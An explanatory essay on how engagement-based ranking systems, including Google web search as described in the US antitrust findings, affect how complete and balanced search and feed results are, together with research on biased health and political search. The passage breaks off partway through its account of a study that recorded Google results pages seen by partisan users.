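# Ranking by predicted clicks, and what it does to complete and balanced information

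## How a ranking system chooses what to show, and what complete and balanced results would require

A ranking system is software that sets the order in which people see items such as search results, social media posts, suggested videos and stories on a news site's front page. There is far more material than anyone can look through, so the order determines much of what people see. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a company figure that Instagram users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. Engineers design a ranking system to maximize a quantity called the ranking objective. On social platforms, this is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Platforms that depend on advertising have a clear reason to choose engagement, since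 more activity brings in more advertising revenue.

People also use these services to find things out, such as whether a drug is safe, what a tax proposal would do, or how a war began. These readers might want results that are comprehensive and balanced, but an engagement objective has no term for either property. Comprehensiveness is the share of a subject's important parts or positions that appears among the items shown. Balance is how closely the space given to rival positions matches a stated standard, such as equal shares or the weight of the evidence. Ranking by predicted engagement works in much the same way on almost all services, but how much it reduces either property is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between services.

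### From candidates to an ordered list

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers and product designers, divides the selection process into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a quick, rough selection from what remains, which can be billions of items, and leaves perhaps a few hundred. Ranking gives each candidate a score for the particular user at that moment and sorts the candidates by score. Finally, re-ranking changes the order for secondary reasons, such as breaking up a run of posts from one source.

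A platform's managers may care about revenue, keeping users for years, and perhaps civic goals. These goals don't help software pick the next post for one person, because nobody can trace a single pick to its effect months later. Engagement data, by contrast, arrive immediately for every post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay therefore treats engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal.

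The score is based on click probability, the system's estimate of how likely a given user is to click a given item if it appears, and on similar estimates for likes, replies and other actions. Most large systems make these estimates from what people with similar histories did when they saw similar items. These histories can be long. By the essay's calculation, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, predictions for individuals are poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems do much better in the aggregate, at finding posts that will appeal to many people and at matching niche material to the few who want it.

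The usual score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

score(user, item) = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(reply) + …

Each P is a prediction for that user and that item, and each w is a number the platform's staff have chosen. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with an 8% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. Another, with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 and ranks higher, although it is less likely to get a like. The company's judgement enters most directly through the weights. X's published documentation, *x algorithm*, describes a final score of this type. Some systems train a neural network to produce the score in one step, but Moehring and colleagues explain that staff still first assign a value to each kind of action, and the network learns from those values.

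The formula can also include terms for things other than engagement, such as how informative an item is or how likely the user would be to say in a survey that it was worth their time. Moehring and colleagues list both among the predictions available to platforms. They regard deliberate signals, such as survey answers and settings that users change themselves, as clearer evidence of what people value than a passing click.

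Ranking systems are commonly compared with the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting engagement. It appeals to legislators because it is simple to describe and check. However, accounts that post most often get the most space, so it is not a neutral baseline, and Moehring and colleagues warn that such feeds reward spam-like behaviour.

### What a click records

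People click items near the top of a list partly because of their position. This tendency, called position bias, makes clicks an unreliable measure of interest. If a user clicks the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, some of that pattern reflects interest and some reflects the order, and the software has to separate the two. If it doesn't, an item ranked first can stay there because its position attracts clicks, which the software then counts in its favor.

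However, users can notice when the top results are poor and adjust how they search. *The Politics of Search* (Granka, 2010) describes experiments in which researchers reversed the order of the ten results on a page. On average, people then spent longer on the page, clicked more results, chose results further down, and were more likely to reword the query.

Engineers can correct for position bias by giving extra weight to clicks in places where few people look. If users look at the fifth slot a quarter as often as the first, a click in the fifth slot counts four times. Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardRank* that research on learning from logged clicks has dealt mainly with this correction, which is called "unbiased learning to rank". "Unbiased" here means that the estimate of what users would click no longer depends on where the items appeared, not that the resulting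 list is fair to rival views. If users' tastes are lopsided, a perfectly corrected system will reproduce that imbalance more exactly.

### The probability ranking principle and its assumption

Sorting by an estimated probability is much older than social media. In document search, the probability ranking principle states that a system will perform as well overall as its information allows if it ranks documents in decreasing order of their probability of being relevant to the user. After the information scientist W. S. Cooper questioned the principle, Robertson (1977) showed in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* that it holds only under certain assumptions. According to Robertson, the main problem is that the principle "considers each document independently of the rest".

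The value of a result can depend on the other results shown with it, so adding up separate scores doesn't capture the value of the whole list. Five articles may each answer a question well, but if they make the same points, a reader who has finished the first gets little from the other four. A result can also be worth more because of what appears beside it, as when a rebuttal is shown next to the claim it rebuts. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a search for a laptop bag, where a row of highly rated bags in the same colour and style can draw less engagement than a mixed row with slightly lower ratings.

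Platforms usually score items one by one because this takes little computation. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, and a company's logs contain user reactions to only a handful of those orders. Platforms then re-rank the scored items to reduce the worst repetition. They do this in their own interest, because a feed with little variety may hold attention today but tire people within weeks, and a mixed feed is more likely to include something a person wants when the platform has guessed wrong. But re-ranking varies topics, formats and posters, so posts from ten different accounts can still all express the same opinion.

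### Measuring completeness and balance

One simple measure of comprehensiveness is subtopic recall. Someone lists the important parts of a subject, or the positions in a dispute, and then calculates the share of them that appear at least once in the first few results. If a medical question has four recognised treatments and the first ten results cover three of them, subtopic recall is 75%. A single mention in the tenth result counts as much as a whole page in the first, and the figure is reliable only if the list of subtopics is.

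The corresponding measure for balance is the share of exposure that each position on an issue receives. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so analysts weight the slots. A standard formula gives the slot in place r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), which makes the first five slots worth 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. A position's share is the combined weight of the slots it occupies, divided by the combined weight of all the slots.

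The share of exposure each view receives cannot by itself show whether a list is balanced. If 90% of specialists hold one view on a question while the public is evenly split, equal exposure would match public opinion but badly misstate the science, and exposure in proportion to expert opinion would strike half the public as censorship. Someone has to choose the standard, and that choice depends on values that measurement cannot supply. Research on fair ranking, such as how to order job candidates on a hiring site, has met the same difficulty. Balagopalan (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, notes that many fairness measures allocate exposure in proportion to "worthiness", which the field has left under-defined, and use relevance scores as a proxy for it. Balagopalan asks for whom the value is meant. A job seeker gains from attention by employers who are likely to hire, while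 an employer gains from seeing people who will stay. In simulations where the relevance scores came from position-biased clicks, the scores generally put items in the right order, but their distribution differed from that of the true worthiness scores, which made small but significant differences to the measured fairness.

Both measures describe what a list contains, not what readers come to believe or how they feel about one another. Political studies often track those feelings as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Someone who rates their own party at 80 out of 100 and the rival party at 20 has a gap of 60. A feed can become more one-sided without changing this gap.

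### A worked example

Suppose a results page has five slots and the subject has three rival views, where 60% of users favour view A, 30% favour B and 10% favour C. Each user clicks each item supporting their own view with probability 0.5 and never clicks anything else. The system has no data on which view each user holds, so an item for A has a click probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, an item for B 0.15 and an item for C 0.05.

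Sorting by click probability fills all five slots with A items if at least five are available. An A supporter clicks at least one of them unless they skip all five, which happens with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Everyone else leaves without clicking. Overall, 58% of users click at least once.

Now suppose the system maximizes the chance that a user clicks at least one item. Each further item for the same view adds less, because it matters only to users who clicked none of the earlier ones. The first A item adds 30 percentage points, the second 15 and the third 7.5. The first B item adds 15 and the second 7.5. The first C item adds 5. Taking the five largest gains gives three A items, two B items and no C items, for a total of 75%. *When Greedy Is Sorting* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) proves that always taking the largest remaining gain produces the best possible list whenever each item serves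 only one group of users, as it does here.

| List, top to bottom | Users who click at least once | Average clicks per user | Subtopic recall | Exposure of A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A | 58% | 1.50 | 1 of 3 | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| A B A B A | 75% | 1.20 | 2 of 3 | 64% / 36% / 0% |
| A B A B C | 72.5% | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 51% / 36% / 13% |

Some variety therefore increases clicks. Giving B two slots raises the share of users who find something from 58% to 75%, so a system with this objective would do it without any civic motive. The system leaves C out because including it would lower that share by 2.5 points. Whether C is correct doesn't affect the calculation. Every figure in the first three columns would be the same if C were the finding of last month's best clinical trial and A were a popular error. C would be included if the page had a sixth slot, or if its following grew to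 about one user in seven and the other two groups shrank in proportion.

The gain from variety also depends on how the company counts clicks. The all-A list produces more clicks in total, 1.5 per user against 1.2, so a system that maximises total clicks would choose it. The example also assumes an unusually high click rate. If supporters clicked each favoured item with a probability of 5%, close to the overall engagement rate on TikTok, a second or third A item would add nearly as much as the first. Even a system that maximises the chance of at least one click would then fill all five slots with A items, because the first B item would rank fifteenth.

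A personalised system that knows each user's view can show A supporters five A items, B supporters five B items and C supporters five C items. About 97% of users then click something. Each user sees only one of the three views, but exposure to A, B and C across the whole population is 60%, 30% and 10%, the same as each group's share of users. A researcher who looked only at these totals might therefore report that the service is balanced.

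### Making variety part of the objective

Research on search-result diversification tries to build such considerations into the ranking. Early methods weighed an item's relevance against its similarity to items already on the list. Later methods list the possible intents behind a query, such as the car or the animal for "jaguar", and reward a ranking for covering them. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) shows that many of these methods protect minorities less than their purpose suggests. If a measure adds up value over items, averaging it over intents weighted by popularity gives the same result as ignoring the intents. The 1.5-against-1.2 comparison is an example of this. The paper also gives a two-slot case where 51% of users want one thing and 49% want another, and a widely used diversity measure still gives its best score to a list that serves only the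 51%.

Their remedy is an objective that measures performance for the worst-served fraction of users instead of the average. In the five-slot example, an objective for the worst-served tenth would bring C back but lose at least 2.5 points. On two collections of search queries and one of film ratings, Takehi and colleagues cut the worst failures by up to 33% while average performance fell by as little as 2%. That is a small loss, if the result holds on a live service. Bhatt and colleagues instead train a model to predict the value of an entire ordered list from logged behaviour. This drops the independence assumption, but the predicted value is still a click or a purchase, so variety counts only to the extent that it produces more of them.

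Methods that work from intents, including the one that Takehi and colleagues propose, must be given a list of those intents and an estimate of how common each one is. Nobody will disagree about the list for "jaguar", but for a query about immigration or vaccines, most of the dispute is about which positions to list. Covering the intents is also a different aim from treating publishers fairly. Takehi and colleagues observe that a system can give every group of items its fair amount of exposure without giving any one user a varied list, as happens with the personalised page above.

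### Public good or market

The argument over whether anyone should intervene began with search engines. *Shaping the web* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2007; first published in 2000) held that search engines systematically favour certain kinds of site and exclude others, partly by design and partly by accident, and that this runs against the ideals that had won the web its wide support. Introna and Nissenbaum regarded the web as a public good and doubted that the market could correct the problem. As the later book chapter *Does Google shape what we know?* recounts, they did not expect competition between engines to secure access to less visible sites. They proposed public oversight, and disclosure of how the engines index and rank sites.

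A decade on, neither had happened, and Granka, who worked at Google as well as at Stanford, argued that competition and choice had achieved much of the same result. More than 60% of searchers used more than one engine, according to a 2008 survey, and dissatisfied users switched. The upside-down experiments suggested that people can tell good results from bad. Publishing the full formula would help spammers more than searchers, and if engines copied one another's formulas, users would have one ordering of the web instead of several. Granka also thought that critics were measuring the wrong thing. The concentration of web traffic on a few sites reflects mass taste, while the strength of a search engine lies in rare and specific queries. Granka thought critics should look at single queries and ask who owns the sites on the page and how much each further result adds, such as whether the eleventh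 result for "diabetes" contains anything that the first ten lack.

Granka's argument is strongest for faults that users can see. Users are much more likely to notice a bad result at the top of a page than a good result that is missing. In the five-slot example, supporters of C find nothing they want and may well switch to another engine, but supporters of A see a page full of results they want to click and no sign that anything is missing. A rival engine with the same objective and similar users would also leave C out. There are few new rivals because, as Granka concedes, building a search engine is very expensive.

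Someone who searches for a view by name will still find it after it drops out of the results for broader queries. This helps only people who already know what to search for, and Granka acknowledges that search engines do little to bring new knowledge to people who have no desire to look for it. On a feed, there is usually no query to refine, and the platform has almost complete control over what it recommends.

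## Google web search: learning the order of results from clicks

Introna and Nissenbaum wanted search engines to disclose how they rank sites. Two decades later, some of that disclosure came from an antitrust trial. The US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and Google engineers testified at a nine-week trial in the autumn of 2023. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Findings 86 to 106 describe how Google collects and uses data on its users' behaviour. Mehta covered this because the data help Google keep ahead of its rivals. The opinion bears only indirectly on whether search results are comprehensive or balanced, because the case was about competition.

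### What Google records

Google logs which results a person clicks, whether and how soon they return to the results page, how long they hover over a result, and how they scroll. The District Court calls all of this click data. Someone who returns after three seconds probably didn't find what they wanted, so click data can indicate disappointment as well as interest. Google also keeps query data, a record of what people search for.

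Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its US rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. The gap is widest for rare queries. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, examined 3.7 million distinct query phrases from Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both.

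Google also uses these data to decide which sites to crawl, meaning to visit and copy, and how often to return. It visits popular sites more often. Queries also help Google decide what to cover in its index, the stored collection of pages that it searches. A page outside the index will probably not appear for any query. Witnesses disagreed about how much clicks matter for indexing. John Giannandrea, who once ran Google's search team, testified that they were not particularly important, while Douglas Oard, a researcher in information retrieval, thought that they helped Google decide which pages to keep.

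### Navboost and the newer models

Google orders results by scoring each page with many signals, which are numerical measures of things like relevance and quality. One of the most powerful has been Navboost, which stores the documents that people clicked after entering each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, called it "just a giant table". Google trained Navboost on 18 months of user data until 2017 and has used 13 months since then. According to the District Court, Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google does in 13 months, which implies that Google collects it about sixteen times as fast. A broader version of Navboost, called Glue, covers the other features on the page, such as maps and images.

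A table of past clicks doesn't help with a query that nobody has entered before. Google has therefore added what the court calls generalisation systems, such as RankBrain, DeepRank and RankBERT, which learn patterns of language and can apply them to queries and pages for which Google has few clicks or none. These systems still need user data for training, but only about a billion examples, whereas the older signals used up to a trillion. MUM, a large language model trained on part of the web and some click data, reached what Lehman described as "essentially human-level performance" on Google's newer scoring measures. Google built three later language models, LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2, without user data.

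None of these models had replaced Navboost. Google balances their scores against the older signals, and Navboost still does better in some respects, such as finding fresh material. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, testified that the company also keeps the older signals because deep-learning systems are much harder to understand and it wants a ranking that its engineers can follow. This testimony dates from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. But Mehta's second *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025), on remedies, held that a rival search engine still could not compete without large amounts of user data.

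### Ten blue links as a question

Internal Google slides that became a trial exhibit explain why the company values these data so highly. According to the accompanying notes, information flows back to Google from users, and the slides' opening picture of search is incomplete without it. That picture shows only a query coming in, scoring systems ranking the pages, and the user getting a list. A click might show that an image was more useful than a web page, and a long look might mean that a panel of facts was interesting. Google logs these reactions, and its scoring teams extract patterns from them. The notes say this "isn't the only way we learn, but the most effective".

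The slides then recommend that Google learn more by putting a question to users without their noticing, giving them enough background to answer it, and providing a way to answer. The main example is the "ten blue links", the traditional list of results. The implicit question is "Which result is best?", the titles and short extracts supply the background, and the user answers with a click. People used to mock Google for its bland page, but according to the notes, that page made the results great.

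A click is good evidence of what a user wants only when the user knows what the options are. For example, some fact cards need an extra tap to open fully. If users can see that the tap will bring up, say, a classification and an overview, tapping shows that they want those things. The tap is weak evidence of what they wanted if they can't tell what they will get.

Within that limit, the case for learning from clicks is strong. Users know what they were looking for, and no staff of reviewers could judge the results of billions of searches a day. The District Court quoted another internal document that summarizes the reasoning: "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good". Its author called this grossly simplified. Mehta accepted that clicks and queries are a strong proxy for what users intend, and described Google as the highest-quality search engine in the industry.

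### What else decides the order

In addition to clicks, Google uses scores from people it employs to rate results. It uses these scores to measure the quality of its unpaid listings and to help train RankEmbed, one of its newer models, alongside a portion of 70 days of search logs. RankEmbed needs a hundredth of the data that earlier models needed and gives better results, especially for rare queries.

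Other signals measure the page itself or its place on the web. The best known is PageRank, which rates a page by the number and importance of the links to it. The District Court found in its remedies opinion that Google builds its quality measures mostly from sources other than user data, though some minor components depend on it. A page can therefore earn a good quality score before anyone has clicked it. Google also scores pages for spam and has a separate signal for popularity. Two exhibits suggested that the popularity signal uses links and visits recorded by Google's Chrome browser, but the judge found too little evidence to determine how much of it comes from user data.

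Position bias affects these clicks as it does clicks on any ranked list. Findings 86 to 106 do not describe how Google corrects for it. Google has the data to do so, because the Glue log records the ranked results on the page along with the clicks, hovers and time spent there.

Web search also differs in purpose from a social feed that ranks by engagement, where the click is itself the goal. According to the trial evidence, Google's search team treats a click mainly as a sign that a page is relevant. A system that counted only clicks would rate a misleading headline as a success if it drew many clicks, even if many users quickly returned to the results. Google's logs also record those quick returns, which are evidence against the page. Web search is therefore a milder case of ranking by predicted clicks than a social feed is.

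### What clicks cannot teach

The court found that Google learns from how people react to the results it shows, but it did not find that this causes Google to leave out important material. That claim is an inference from how the data are produced. It has two parts, and the second is harder to answer.

Nobody can click a result that Google did not show. Suppose 10,000 people enter the same query. Page P appears for all of them and gets 3,000 clicks, page Q appears for all of them and gets none, and page R never appears. A table of clicks has zeros for both Q and R, even though people had the chance to click only Q. With a log that also records which results appeared, as Glue does, Google can distinguish Q from R, but it still can't tell how many people would have clicked R.

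Google can reduce the problem of missing clicks through engineering and traffic. R may still rank well if it matches the words of the query, has many good links, or resembles pages that people clicked for similar queries. The generalisation systems exist largely for pages that lack clicks. An engine can also show R to a small share of users and see whether they click it. Large engines can run many more of these trials than small ones. Gabriel Weinberg, the head of the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that his company lacked the scale to experiment as much as it wanted.

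A user can be satisfied with incomplete results. Suppose that the results for the medical question in the previous section cover only three of the four recognised treatments. A reader clicks a clear article about one of them, reads it and doesn't return to the results. In the log, this looks like a successful search. The click can show which result the reader preferred, but it can't show that the fourth treatment is missing, and a reader who has never heard of that treatment wouldn't report the gap anyway.

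The log contains some evidence of omissions. People who notice that something is missing can return to the results page, scroll further or reword the query, and Google records all of that. It cannot learn in this way about gaps that users don't notice, and those gaps matter most to someone new to a subject.

More trials of the missing page would not necessarily get it into the results either. If an engine tested an item for view C from the five-slot example on a million people, it would estimate the 5% click probability very accurately and still leave the item out, because it ranks by clicks.

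The other signals could put C back, for instance if its best page came from a medical school with many links, but they would do so because that page is good, not because the list lacks C. PageRank applies to single pages, and the court describes the human scores in the RankEmbed data as scores of web pages too. Scoring each page separately relies on the assumption of independence that Robertson identified in 1977. Google may also re-rank its results for variety, as large services commonly do, but findings 86 to 106 do not cover that step. The trial record shows how an omission could go unnoticed, but only studies of actual results pages can show how often Google's results are one-sided.

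### The order to share data with rivals

Mehta found that Google's contracts gave it more user data than rivals could collect. In September 2025 the District Court ordered Google to share some of its data with "qualified competitors". It refused to make Google sell Chrome and allowed it to keep paying Apple and others for preset placement, though not under exclusive contracts.

These companies will get the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, up to a limit that the court left to be set later. They will also get one snapshot of data on the pages in Google's web index, including each page's address, when Google first saw it and last crawled it, and its spam score. Google does not have to share its ranking models and signals, its measures of quality and popularity, or the scores from its human raters. Rivals can also license Google's search results for a time while they build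 their own systems.

The economist Kevin Murphy, testifying for Google, argued that sharing the data would weaken everyone's incentive to innovate, since Google would have to give away some of the returns on its work and rivals could rely on that work instead of doing their own. The computer scientist James Allan, also a Google witness, testified that a competitor could use the data to train a language model to mimic Google's ranking. Mehta thought both dangers were overstated, partly because he had narrowed the government's original request. He took the privacy objection more seriously. A query about a rare disease from someone in a small town can identify that person even without a name, so Google must filter the data before handing it over.

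A third *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on December 5, explained the terms of the final judgment. A company qualifies if it meets security standards, poses no risk to national security and shows that it plans to compete. It must requalify every year. It may not sell or pass on the data without permission from the court or a technical committee that helps enforce the judgment. It may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product, including by improving the algorithms behind such a product. Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble requalifying.

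### The appeal and the European order

Google filed its notice of appeal on January 16, 2026, and asked for a pause during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal on February 3 (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). On May 7 Mehta declined to suspend the data sharing, because it was still months away and no one could yet show concrete harm. MLex (2026) reported that the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

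In July the enforcers urged the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the monopoly finding overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the case was still undecided in early December 2026.

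European regulators have issued a similar order, which *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported on July 16. The order rests on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, and covers "ranking, query, click and view data", according to a letter by Talus (2026), who chairs the EU's data protection board. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals, including AI chatbots, are to get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Deliveries could begin in early 2027. Google sued on September 29 and asked the court in Luxembourg to suspend the order, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026).

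### Would rivals with the same clicks show people more?

Granka expected competition between search engines to provide much of what critics wanted from regulation. Such competition requires rivals good enough to use, and shared data should help produce them. Weinberg told the District Court that access to Google's user data would probably speed up DuckDuckGo's work by years, especially on rare queries. If several good engines ranked the web differently, a page that one left out could appear on another.

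However, the shared clicks will not by themselves make the engines rank differently. Every click in Google's log is on a page that Google chose and positioned, so a rival that trains its system to predict those clicks will inherit the gaps in them. Mehta was not much worried about imitation, because Allan had not claimed that a copy could be as good as Google, and an imperfect copy can still be a useful competitor. But an imperfect copy of the same ranking offers much less to someone hoping to see a wider range of material. The licensed results offer nothing new while a rival depends on them, since they are Google's own results on another company's page.

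Information about the index looks more promising. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that his company found it especially hard to answer queries that depend on uncommon sources, because "we may not know that they even exist". OpenAI would learn of many such pages from a list of addresses in Google's index. The list comes without Google's quality or popularity scores, so each rival would have to judge the pages itself.

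Query data could also help, because search logs are a natural source for the lists of intents and their frequencies that the diversification methods studied by Takehi and colleagues require. A rival could train on the same records as Google but choose an objective that protects the worst-served users. The licence, as Mehta explained it, would allow this. It is unclear whether any company would want to, since the order requires rivals to compete but does not require them to broaden what people see.

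Privacy filters will remove some of the most useful records. A common technique keeps a record only if enough people share its details, which removes rare queries first. When Google released data in Europe under its own filters, it excluded 99% of queries, according to testimony in the US case. The new European order is less strict, but Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, reports that it still withholds queries containing words that fewer than 50 people have used. It also releases records only where at least 1,000 signed-in users share a region, device type and language. Rivals have the fewest clicks of their own for queries about little-known subjects, so the filters limit the shared data's benefit for the queries where it would help rivals most.

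A rival with broader results would still need people to use it. The District Court cited an estimate by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, the share of users who click a link they see, from 23.5% to 24.8%. Bing's market share would change by only about one percent. The estimate covers desktop browser searches, and Mehta thought the gain might be larger on phones, where Bing is much weaker. The study also measured quality by clicks, so a more complete page would have counted as better only if people clicked on it more.

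Preset placement probably matters more than an improvement of that size. Google handles 80% of searches on Windows computers, but the District Court found that Bing handles about 80% of those made in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is preset. Some Edge users may prefer Microsoft, though Mehta did not think loyalty could explain the whole difference. Granka's argument depends on dissatisfied users moving to another engine, but many people stay with whichever one came with the device. The states argue in their appeal that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. If Google does buy them, a rival could use the shared data to build a more complete results page and still have few people use it.

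## Search on health and political questions: are the results one-sided?

The Google trial record does not establish how often a results page gives mostly one side of a question. Studies of searches can help answer that. If a page is one-sided, the cause may be the ranking, the supply of pages to rank, or the words the user typed. Even when the page is mixed, the user may open only the results that suit them. Researchers have studied these causes mainly in searches about health and politics. On health questions, they can compare the results with physicians' answers or reviews of clinical trials. Political questions rarely have an agreed answer, so researchers compare what different people see.

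### Yes-or-no health questions

Ryen White, a researcher at Microsoft, produced the best-known early evidence in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013). White took health questions with a yes-or-no answer and got consensus answers from physicians. He then surveyed people about past searches, had people label the answers given in a search engine's results and captions, and analysed a large log of behaviour on that engine. Searchers favoured positive information over negative more than the physicians' answers justified. The engine's results also strongly favoured one answer, usually "yes", whether or not it was correct. About half of the answers that searchers settled on were wrong. The top results gave the correct answer less than half the time, according to a summary of White's work in Germano and Sobbrio's *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018).

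Ranking was only partly responsible for the one-sided results. In *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, White and Awadallah (2014) found that the indexed pages were significantly biased, so even a random selection from the index would have been skewed. Certain ranking signals and query words reinforced the bias, and the results amplified leanings that searchers already had. For questions about treatments, such as whether melatonin works for jet lag, White found that search engines favoured pages saying a treatment helps, even when the evidence was inconclusive or negative.

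Clicks can feed this bias back into the ranking. White explains in *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* that people's beliefs about the likely answer affect which results they choose, and that these choices, added up over many searchers, can skew a ranking that learns from them. A system like Navboost, which stores past clicks, is vulnerable to this. White tested a balanced set of medical questions, such as "is congestive heart failure a heart attack?", and found that searching changed people's beliefs only slightly. In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz measured beliefs about treatments before, during and after a search and compared them with the Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. People's initial beliefs influenced their final ones, and there were signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view.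 Some of the wrong answers in the 2013 study may therefore be beliefs that people held before they searched.

White's figures may not hold today, because they describe search engines of the early 2010s, before Google added the language models covered in the previous section. Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search*, built a model that uses the opinions in medical papers, and measures of those papers' impact, to assess whether a treatment works. The model was less prone to bias than people were, but the study doesn't show whether search results still lean towards "yes".

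### Queries that assume an answer

Search results can all be relevant and still be one-sided. Someone who types "caffeine health risks", for example, will get pages about risks. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested how much this matters in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They preregistered 14 of the studies.

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each topic they were given. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. The share of terms that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The lean matched the writer's beliefs only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among 713 other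 people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had chosen their words to confirm their beliefs, so most of the slant was apparently unintentional.

In six studies with 1,658 people, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned each person one of two opposite terms to search on Google, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates at the low end and 1.39 for nuclear energy at the high end. When 251 people saw identical results under different caffeine queries, their beliefs did not differ, so the wording alone did not cause the effect. The search term also affected what people did. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated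 energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

Most people would not have typed such one-sided terms themselves, so these studies overstate the effect on an ordinary search. A study closer to normal use asked 751 people to write their own search term for caffeine's health effects, then had a randomly chosen half search for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead. Among people who used their own terms, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. With the broad term, the figure was 0.55. The direction of the query accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64. Slanted queries therefore explain a small part of why people's beliefs stay roughly the same after a search, and broader results weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs but do not remove it.

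Asking users to correct the problem themselves did not work well. In a small study of 130 people, a second search made no significant difference. Prompting people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite query reduced the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

Leung and Urminsky then built a search engine that changed the results without telling the user. Participants typed their own query, and the engine fetched Google results for a different one. One version returned the ten results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Another, tested in a study of 193 people, alternated results for that query with results for the participant's own. Average belief was 4.72 with the alternating list and 4.22 with the ordinary one. A third version, tested in a study of 770 people, combined positive and negative results about age and thinking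 ability. Average belief was 3.88 with the combined list and 3.28 with the ordinary one. Chatbots told to answer broadly had a similar effect.

Users did not rate the broader results as significantly less useful or less relevant in any of these studies. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. These findings are encouraging, but the study participants were researching an assigned subject, and a person with a real worry may be less patient with results they didn't ask for. A company that judges its results by clicks could also see the broader list as worse.

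The studies measured how much beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results would only hinder someone looking for the Eiffel Tower's opening hours. On a subject with a lot of misinformation, such as where Barack Obama was born, a broader search could expose people to false claims they would otherwise not have seen. Leung and Urminsky also expect smaller effects on political topics where people resist changing their minds. Someone also has to choose the broad query, and on a disputed subject that is as hard as listing the intents for a diversification method.

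### What Google showed partisans and what they opened

If slanted queries were common in politics, supporters of opposing parties should see different results, and there is some evidence that they search differently. After the November 2020 US presidential election, users in states with a higher Republican vote searched more for phrases like "Trump won" relative to "Biden win", with a correlation of 0.53 across the states and Washington, DC.

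Ronald Robertson, Green and colleagues directly recorded what appeared on people's screens, which search trends do not show. *Nature* published their study, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), in 2023. Volunteers answered a survey and installed a browser extension that saved a copy of each Google results page they saw. The published analysis covers about 102,000 searches by 275 people in 2018 and 226,000 by 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers work.

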